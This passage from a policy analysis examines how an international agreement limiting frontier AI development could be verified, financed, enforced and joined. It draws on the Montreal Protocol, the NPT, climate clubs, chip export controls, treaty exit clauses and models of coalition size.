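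Some suspicions will need human judgement, but inspectors can't be made to forget what they see. In the most extreme version of the Oxford proposal, inspectors who had seen secret material would live and work in isolation for years, and could tell the outside world only whether the inspected state had complied. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would work in most cases, but would keep it in reserve for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement.

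Several of these protections take time, which conflicts with the need for a quick response. A state might agree to release its data only after a delay, once the data are less sensitive. That would protect its secrets but also give a cheat a head start. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens cooperation by about four months, and a delay in seeing the evidence would have a similar effect. The safest arrangement for the inspected state may therefore be too slow for its rival, especially late in a pause.

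Baker and colleagues add that monitoring can concentrate power. A device that reports what a chip is doing might also be able to switch the chip off, and whoever controls the device could use it for purposes other than enforcing the treaty. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### States that cannot check for themselves

Few countries have the satellites, intelligence agencies and chip engineers to do their own monitoring. MIRI's draft gives special support to separate American and Chinese checks. This makes sense for two governments that don't trust each other, but it leaves everyone else to decide whose conclusions to believe. If Washington accused Beijing of a breakout based on intercepted messages, it might refuse to show them to other governments to avoid exposing its sources. A country asked to join sanctions would then have to take the accusation on trust.

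Most states rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check one another's nuclear promises, and its inspectors report to all its members. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that international institutions often verify compliance with treaties, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods to see which could work for AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as the ability to confirm independently how AI systems were trained, what they can do and whether their safety tests were done properly.

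An international inspectorate would help smaller states, but it would make secrets harder to protect because people from more governments would be near the sensitive material. The neutral data centre could partly solve this by sending every member the same verdict without showing any of them the data. Smaller states would still need experts who could examine the testing code. Otherwise, they would have to trust whoever wrote it. They could share the cost by training these experts together.

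Even prompt and honest findings would give these states less protection than they give the United States or China. In Gan's model, a state that cheats fears exposure because its rival will restart a frontier programme. A country without such a programme cannot respond this way, so its safety depends on one of the great powers choosing to respond. If Washington and Beijing each decided to overlook the other's violations, a country with no monitoring of its own might never find out.

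## Payments, penalties and exit clauses

A state that cannot check on its rivals, or that expects to catch up with them, may refuse a development limit as it stands. Negotiators can try to change its mind by paying it to join, punishing it for staying out, or promising that it may leave later. Leaving exit aside for now, a state joins if

V + qS > O − P

where V is what membership is worth to it before any payment, S is the payment on offer, q is its confidence that the payment will arrive, O is what staying out is worth, and P is the penalty for staying out. Suppose staying out is worth 100 to a government and membership is worth 80. If others promise it 30 and it thinks they are as likely as not to pay, the promise is worth 15, and it will join only if the penalty is more than 5.

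Payments and penalties have the same effect in this formula, but payments cost the other members more with each state that accepts one, while penalties cost them nothing if every state joins. Members that have to impose a penalty usually lose some trade themselves.

### Time and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used no more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. The country would then measure its cuts against that level or its average for 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower. East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), printed these terms.

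This was not enough for China and India, which stayed out at first and argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, although both countries also faced trade restrictions if they stayed out.

The Multilateral Fund had $160 million for its first three years, 1991 to 1993. Its three-year budgets then ranged from $450 million to $573 million until 2023, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. By 2026 the treaty had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which are substitutes that do not harm the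 ozone layer but warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets for these gases, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

The payments have become less reliable. In November 2026, governments agreed to provide $695 million for 2027 to 2029 (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026), so governments agreed to cover between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need. Under the treaty, a developing country that cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived can notify the other parties, who must consider its case before they start proceedings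 against it.

A fund for AI would probably have to be much larger than the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, whose budgets from 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, half of what private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025 alone. The Multilateral Fund could be cheap because the chemicals being phased out had substitutes, so refrigerators could keep food cold with a different gas. A government that wants superintelligence for military superiority has no such substitute.

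A grace period would also be riskier in an AI agreement than in a ban on chemicals. A small country that kept using a little of a banned chemical did a little damage, but a single training run might produce a dangerous system. Negotiators could give poorer countries more time to register their chips or set up an inspectorate, but couldn't safely exempt those countries from the ceiling on training.

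Paying states to give something up can also encourage them to acquire it. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon-credit scheme, chemical plants earned credits by destroying a waste gas called HFC-23, and researchers found signs that some plants had produced more of it to destroy. A government might similarly start a frontier AI programme to be paid for closing it. Negotiators could discourage this by basing payments on what each state had before talks began.

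### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) offered technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits other members to help them develop it where they can. In Article VI, the nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate towards disarmament. This was a fairly good exchange for a country that wanted power stations and medical isotopes more than a bomb, especially if its neighbours also gave up the bomb.

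Many non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained that the other side hasn't kept its promises. The nuclear-armed states still have their weapons, and after India's test in 1974, suppliers of nuclear technology formed a group that restricted exports, particularly of equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main export condition, although India had never joined the treaty, so members could reasonably ask what they had gained from their own restraint.

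Nuclear suppliers had reason to be careful, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear device in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing chips or AI models to win support for a limit would carry the same danger, since the technology might help a state do what the agreement forbids. But if suppliers hold back the most useful technology for that reason, recipients can accuse them of breaking the bargain.

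*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, recounts the argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Those conditions, rather than access to technology, brought the superpowers together, and they could then offer inducements to other states. By analogy, benefit sharing might bring smaller states into an AI limit that Washington and Beijing already wanted, but it would be much less likely to persuade those two to agree in the first place.

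### Trade penalties and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol also penalised states that stayed out. The 1987 text of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members. From 1993, developing countries that were members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. The amended version, also published by the Secretariat, dates the first import ban to 1 January 1990 and adds bans on chemicals that the parties later agreed to control.

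These rules made joining more attractive as membership grew. A refrigerator maker in a non-member country would hardly notice losing a few small markets, but would suffer badly if most of the world's buyers were in member countries. The import bans also made it harder for a factory to escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members.

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a similar penalty for countries that leave others to pay for cutting carbon emissions. Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 world regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs barely cut emissions. A tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions at the lower carbon prices, but participation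 was much lower at $100.

Fewer countries will join as the limit becomes more costly, because the penalty for staying out has to outweigh the cost of joining. Suppose a country earns 20 per cent of its income by selling goods to members. If the limit would cost it 0.2 per cent of its income, members need a tariff that costs it more than 1 per cent of the value of those sales. If the limit would cost 5 per cent, the tariff has to cost it more than a quarter of their value. If the limit would cost 20 per cent, losing all the sales would only equal the cost of joining. A trade club could therefore influence a country that imports its AI and depends on foreign markets, but it would do little to persuade a government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future. The United States and China could also retaliate with their own penalties.

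### What could be offered in AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible offers into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money, and suggests making them conditional on taking part in safety agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also suggests that sharing resources and technology could attract states that are not at the frontier. There is demand for such offers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI development on its current course risks excluding billions of people from the benefits.

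Access to models is probably the easiest benefit to give. A company can run a model on its own servers, let customers in another country use it over the internet, and monitor what they do with it. This would help a country that wanted better medical advice or translation without giving it the means to train a rival system. But companies already sell their models in most countries, and people can download others for free, so the offer would attract states only if it were better or cheaper than what non-members can get. Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a month's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, equal to 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A subsidy would therefore be worth something, though prices were falling quickly, and it would do little for the third of the world's population without reliable internet access.

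Sharing compute is more valuable and more dangerous. A shared data centre could let local developers build systems in their own languages, and might reassure a government that it was not giving up its technological future. But it could also help a state catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which sharing technology draws a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the drawback is that closing the capability gap makes the leader harder to persuade, although it makes the follower easier to persuade. Cloud providers could reduce the danger by checking what kinds of work customers run on shared chips. Hardware controls might do this more securely, but Dennis and colleagues say these controls need substantial research.

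Money is the most flexible offer, since a government can spend it on whatever it needs most. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a related proposal, a Windfall Trust that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of all living people. A trust that paid everyone regardless of what their governments did might be fair, but it would give no government a reason to sign an agreement. To work as an inducement, the trust would have to withhold money from people in non-member states, who may have had no say in the decision.

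Joint safety research would let states share in work they might not be able to do alone. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for an international laboratory, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. The history of nuclear safety suggests that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on some subjects than others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that more complex safety technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments could therefore start with shared tests for dangerous behaviour before moving to methods that reveal how their best models work.

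### Chip controls as a penalty

The most obvious penalty in AI is to deny chips to states that refuse to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. He considers the American export controls of October 2022 the beginnings of such a regime. Scholefield and colleagues describe a broader plan in which an international organisation would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. MIRI's draft combines chip controls with economic sanctions, although Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger.

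So far, the export controls provide little evidence that denying a state chips makes it more likely to cooperate. The United States introduced them to slow China down, and China could not end them by agreeing to limit AI. A penalty that a state cannot end by cooperating gives it no reason to join an agreement, though it does give it a reason to find another supplier.

Events in 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether export controls can be part of a bargain. In April the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would allow them again. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing was apparently willing to give up some computing power to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. That autumn, however, the two countries struck a bargain that included export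 controls. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The bargain was about trade and did not limit either country's AI.

The controls have not made China self-sufficient in chips, since it relies on smuggled ones. They have probably made Beijing more determined to make its own, but China was already trying to do that before 2022, so it is hard to say how much difference the controls made.

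In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo said that export controls on chips had probably made a US-Chinese deal less likely. His main concern was smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where smuggled chips are, it cannot prove that it has declared everything, even if it sincerely wants an agreement. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

Denying a country AI chips might lead it to build its own chip factories, which would make a future limit harder to enforce. Under the Montreal Protocol, self-sufficiency could further the treaty's aim, because a country that couldn't buy the banned chemicals might develop substitutes. Members of an AI agreement would have a better chance of keeping a state from building its own factories if they offered chips, under inspection, to any state that joined. They would need to make the offer before the state had spent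 heavily on its own industry.

### Why a rival may not believe the promise

Payments are hardest to arrange between the states that matter most. If the United States agreed to pay China to stop frontier development, it would have less to fear from a Chinese programme, and less reason to keep paying, once China's engineers had found other work and its chips had aged. Beijing can foresee this before it signs. Like the rising state in Fearon's model, Washington cannot easily make a believable promise not to use its future strength.

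Suppose China values continuing its AI programme at 100, and the United States offers it 15 a year for ten years, or 150 in total, starting on the day China joins the agreement. If China sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the payments will stop for good, it can expect to receive only about 67. It would accept only if it put that chance below about 9 per cent a year.

Past promises give little reason for confidence. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries met the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns and committed anything above the cap to a non-profit, but the press later reported that it planned to drop the cap to attract more investment. Dennis and colleagues also warn that states could become dependent on shared AI and then face pressure to make political concessions to keep it.

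Washington could pay more at the start. In the example, if it paid 75 immediately and 7.5 a year for ten years, the total would still be 150, but Beijing could expect to receive about 108 and should accept. Washington would then bear the risk, since Beijing could take the 75 and restart its programme.

Benefits differ in how easily the giver can stop them and how much they would help the recipient to race:

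| Benefit | Can the giver stop it? | Would it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the giver's servers | Yes, immediately | Slightly |
| Annual payments | Yes | Yes, if the recipient can buy chips |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes, by freezing them | Yes, if the recipient can sell them and buy chips |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Only with a remote switch | Yes |
| Published research | Only future publications | Yes |

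A Chinese stake in American AI companies would be as exposed as the Russian central bank reserves, worth about $300 billion, that Western governments froze in 2022. Published research is much harder to take back, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A's openness would be a serious concession to China. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms and, in return, lock in some of its advantage in compute. This exchange should be more credible than a promise of annual payments, because both sides would receive part of what they wanted early on.

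The leading state might also be the one that needs persuading. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race could prefer a treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of doom. They suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions if the leader still refused. The leader could more easily believe those promises if it kept enough capability to restart development when the trailing state broke them.

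A follower could protect itself in the same way by stopping its programme without dismantling it, and resuming work if the payments ended. But the staff and equipment that made its threat to resume believable would also help it break out of the agreement, so the other side would need better monitoring.

Plan A's kill switches offer some protection against a large betrayal, but they are a poor way to collect a late payment. Kokotajlo expects a government to use them only in a dire situation, since its rival would probably use its own in return. A government that withheld a tenth of what it owed could therefore reasonably expect to go unpunished. The proposed data centres in third countries have the same problem. They also create new obligations, because Kokotajlo suggests that host countries might receive money, access to information about what the machines were doing, or even part ownership.

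An international fund could make payments less dependent on one government, and negotiators could require several years' money in advance. Governments would still have to refill the fund eventually, and the Multilateral Fund's 2026 budget shows how far they can fall short even when a treaty is working well. No fund or escrow account would help much against a state that already had a decisive superintelligence. The follower would have to prevent the other state from getting one, or rely on the winner's goodwill.

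### The right to leave

A government may be willing to accept a limit now but worry about what it will want in five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of eight earlier treaties, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol as one:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
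| START | 15 years, extendable | 6 months | Ran its full term |
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
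| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left twice |
| Ozone treaties | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |

None of the eight treaties sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Several arms control treaties allow this only if "extraordinary events" have endangered the state's supreme interests, but in practice each state judges that for itself. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, President George W. Bush said it hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. (Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, although Finke gives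 six.)

Finke considers a cap on training compute like MIRI's, signed by China and NATO members. He assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's data centres and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the cap could safely rise. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

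This partly follows the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so he would impose the cap first and leave the conditions for relaxing it until later. Nobody yet knows what evidence should be enough to relax the cap. Companies with money at stake might technically meet a condition without making their systems safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap might deliberately cause AI accidents.

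If the agreement expires by default, a state that wants to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties might be enough to move to the next stage, but a great power is unlikely to let others outvote it. Under MIRI's draft, the existing cap stays in place when the council cannot agree, which favors whichever side wants to keep it. Finke also notes that developers who expected the agreement to expire could use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid restart.

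During the term, a state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke reaches this figure by imagining a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, and developers have completed a frontier facility in about four. Members could therefore give four months' notice and leave before the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau. The notice period might have to be even shorter if construction became faster, but it could be longer if members could monitor or prevent a build-up outside the agreement.

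Finke's calculation concerns an outside threat, but the remaining members also need time to respond to the state that leaves. Longer notice is better for them, though a state planning to cheat wouldn't give any. Four months would probably be enough for the leader to restart, since even a one- or two-month delay seriously weakens deterrence in Gan's model.

A right to leave can make a hesitant state willing to join. Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 from membership and a 40 per cent chance of losing 20, and will find out which only after joining. If it can't leave, its expected result is a loss of 2, so it refuses. If it can leave after losing only 2, its expected result is a gain of 5.2, so it joins. A longer notice period would reduce this benefit, because the state would lose more before it could leave. If it lost 15 instead of 2, the expected gain would fall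 to zero.

The right to leave also makes the limit less dependable for everyone else. If three governments joined, each with about a 60 per cent chance of staying, and their circumstances were independent, the chance that all three would stay would be 22 per cent. A fourth government that would have accepted a lasting limit might refuse one that was likely to fail. Members might also threaten to leave whenever they wanted better terms.

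Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which did not allow early withdrawal, and to the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a state can usually leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the other parties consent, although an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances may sometimes justify leaving. Omitting the clause would make the limit firmer, but it would also give a government unsure of its future interests more reason to stay out, and a government that joined and later changed its mind might break the agreement.

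Negotiators could keep the right to leave but withdraw benefits from states that use it. A state that left could immediately lose its annual payments and its access to other members' models. The other members would find it harder to take back chips on its territory or research its scientists had already read, so a state that received most of its benefits in those forms could join, collect them and leave.

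## How many states have to take part

Each additional government that a limit on AI development depends on could refuse, cheat or leave, which is a reason to keep the group small. But a small group leaves everyone else free to build the AI systems its members have given up. The number of states needed therefore depends on who else could build those systems and whether the members could stop them.

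### The case for two and the case for more

The United States and China together hold between 82 and 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to estimates from Epoch AI and MUFG. A deal between just these two would cover most of that compute and be quick to amend. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the agreement stays flexible. They expect nearly all other states to follow the two leaders, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* also suggests that American and Chinese membership could be a powerful incentive for others to sign.

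The rest of the world still has 10 to 18 per cent of the about 20 million frontier AI chips, or roughly two to four million. Because of what others could do with these chips, MIRI estimates that a US-Chinese pause would hold for perhaps a couple of years without global enforcement.

A country outside an agreement can also undermine a limit without training a superintelligence. In a post about states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI describes several ways. A member could secretly move its research to an outsider's territory. Few people can advance frontier AI, so an outsider could gain a lot by hiring a handful of them. An outsider's companies could sell AI services more cheaply because they paid nothing for inspections, and their competitors in member states would then lobby to leave. Members also have to pay to watch even harmless outsiders, and at the beginning there are the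 fewest members and the most outsiders.

MIRI proposes, among other measures, that member states forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who emigrated to continue such research would risk arrest. A government can pass this kind of law alone, but it would need another country's help to arrest someone there.

That help may be harder to get from a country that had no part in writing the rules. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary on that September's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, says the two leading AI powers "have instead built a private room for themselves". It warns that talks about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities, much as it argued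 against the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries that share this view might still comply under pressure, but they would have less reason to report a suspicious data centre.

### Why most states leave the work to a few

The best-known model of treaty membership comes from the economist Scott Barrett, whose *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the problem. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out the model in its simplest form. N identical states each decide whether to cut pollution. Cutting costs a state c and gives every state a benefit b, even those that make no cuts. Because b is smaller than c, no state would act alone, but Nb is larger than c, so all would be better off if all acted.

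A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The members act together, and they give up if too few of them remain for the effort to pay. The number of members that holds is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. If joining costs 10 and gives every state 3, c/b is 3.33, so the number is four:

| Members | What each member gets | What a member gets by leaving | Result |
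|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 | The effort doesn't pay |
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other three give up | The treaty holds |
| 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 12, because the other four carry on | One member leaves |

In a world of 20 states, four join and get 2 each, while the 16 that stay out get 12 each, for a total of 200. If all 20 joined, each would get 50, for a total of 1,000.

Making the problem more important doesn't help. For all N states to stay in the agreement in this model, c/b has to be more than N − 1, so each state's gain from full cooperation, Nb − c, is less than b (3 in the example). *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating are small, and that for other problems even three countries are too many.

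Real treaties are much larger than this. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, put the average environmental agreement at 25 members and offer one explanation. When a country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to join. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested can expect others to demand deeper cuts from it in the next round. Staying out therefore hurts the outsider too, so more countries join.

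A long list of members may also mean that the treaty requires little of them. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed Barrett's, including a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable coalition. In the simple example, a member that leaves a group of five or more saves 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A charge of more than 7 would therefore keep members in, however large the group. MIRI's agreement has a similar provision, which would require a state that withdrew to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters. But such measures apply only to governments that have joined,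 and a powerful one might refuse to comply.

Inspection adds to the cost of membership. McEvoy and Stranlund find that, as a result, fewer problems are worth a treaty, but a treaty that does form needs more members to be worthwhile. If inspection cost each member another 3 in the example, the smallest group that could cover its costs would have five members instead of four.

### When one outsider is enough

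In Barrett's model, every country's contribution counts the same, so if four countries out of 20 take part, they achieve a fifth of the possible cut in pollution. A limit on superintelligence, by contrast, fails completely if 19 countries stop and the twentieth builds it.

Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* contrasts climate change, which depends on everyone's combined emissions, with the eradication of smallpox, which depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still exist, whatever other countries had done.

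An essential party is a state whose absence alone would defeat the limit. Every country was essential to eradicating smallpox, but only the states that could build a dangerous system are essential to limiting AI. A country without chips or researchers can be protected by a limit without joining it, and its absence would do little harm.

An essential party gains nothing by free-riding, because the limit fails without it. Suppose five states could build superintelligence, and each would lose 10 by joining a limit and gain 15 from it, but would gain only if all five joined. If one state leaves, its net gain falls from 5 to 0, because the others will abandon the limit. All five therefore have a reason to stay. But this is an assurance game, so none will join if each expects another to refuse.

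An AI limit differs from smallpox eradication in that no country stood to gain from keeping smallpox at home, but a state that left the limit might get superintelligence first. If it valued that chance at more than 5, it would leave. A state whose participation is essential also has bargaining power. The other four would gain 20 between them from its signature, so it could demand a payment of nearly that much.

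A state whose participation is essential can be willing to join an agreement and still be unable to control what happens on its territory. Somalia had a working government when smallpox was eliminated there in 1977. It lost that government in 1991, after which eradication might not have been possible.

The chance that every essential state stays in an agreement falls quickly as the number of such states grows. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all stay is about 90 per cent for two states, 77 per cent for five and 60 per cent for ten. For ten states to be as reliable as two, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of staying. If the 95 per cent chance applies to a single year, the chance that all stay for ten years is about 36 per cent for two states and less than 1 per cent for ten.

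The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because one crisis could drive several states out at once and a shared fear of AI could keep them all in. Without that assumption, the chance that all ten stay could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two would ever leave together, to 95 per cent, the same as for a single state, if they would all stay or leave together.

Negotiators have tried naming the essential parties in advance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States and China signed but never ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, so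 the treaty may have helped to establish a norm against testing. One exception is a respectable result for nuclear testing, but a single state that built superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an agreement not to build it.

### Cheaper training makes more states essential

Few states can train a frontier model today, but the number will grow if training keeps getting cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given result. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years.

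Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language modelling, it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four a year. These differences compound over five years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half speed would need nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The last column below shows how many chips could reach the same result in the same time five years later, at each rate.

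| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after five years | H100s needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | About 500 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | About 40 |
| 4 times | 10²³ | About 10 |
| 5.3 times | 2 × 10²² | 2 or 3 |

At MIRI's 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million and 40 cost about $1.3 million. A cluster of 10,000 is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, while 40 would fit in a room and ten would be too few to be monitored under MIRI's draft. The smallest numbers may be too low, because a few chips might not have enough memory for a large model. Past rates of progress may also not continue, especially if governments restrict research. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so nobody can say when a small state could afford it.

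Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would help a state outside the agreement catch up faster, because it would need compute only for further training. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much, but either lag is short compared with a pause of several years. If the leading companies stopped and others kept publishing models, the best downloadable model would soon be as good as anything the members had.

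States can also become capable by pooling their resources. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" together probably have enough existing, planned and attainable computing capacity to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to go home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* finds that no middle power can match the two leaders in every part of the industry, and it also recommends a collective effort. If such an effort succeeded, a US-Chinese pact would need the agreement of the states behind it too.

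In a post for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Inspectors would then need access almost everywhere. A pact that starts with two governments therefore has to add others before that point, and the governments can't know when it will come.

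### Who holds the choke points

The difficulty of making AI chips pulls the other way. A country that cannot make them has to buy them, and a few companies control each step:

| Step | Main companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
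| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

MIRI's post argues that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders would have to rely on the chips they already owned, which would gradually wear out.

The Netherlands is unlikely to build superintelligence by itself, but if it sold lithography machines to any buyer, more states would eventually be able to. Controlling supply therefore requires the cooperation of the Netherlands and the other states that hold choke points. Alexander isn't worried about getting their consent, and calls them "client states kept on very short leashes". That fits the record of the Dutch government, which under heavy American pressure has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Taiwan fits the description less well.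 Beijing claims the island and Washington arms it, so a US-Chinese pact would need joint inspection of factories in the place the two are most likely to fight over.

Choke points also become less effective as training needs less compute. If a country outside the agreement has 10,000 H100s and a fifth of those remaining fail each year, it has about 3,300 after five years. But if the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the country then needs only about 40 H100s to do what once took 10,000. Cutting off new chips delays most countries but does little to hold back one that already has a modest stock and good researchers.

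China is trying to copy every step in the table. If it succeeds, it could supply chips to buyers that American allies refuse, but an agreement that includes China could still control both sources.

### Four ways to build a coalition

| Design | What it could restrain | Whom it leaves out | How it would widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China pact that others join later | The two leading programmes and most compute | Everyone else, while the two write the rules | Offers of chips and models, and pressure on holdouts |
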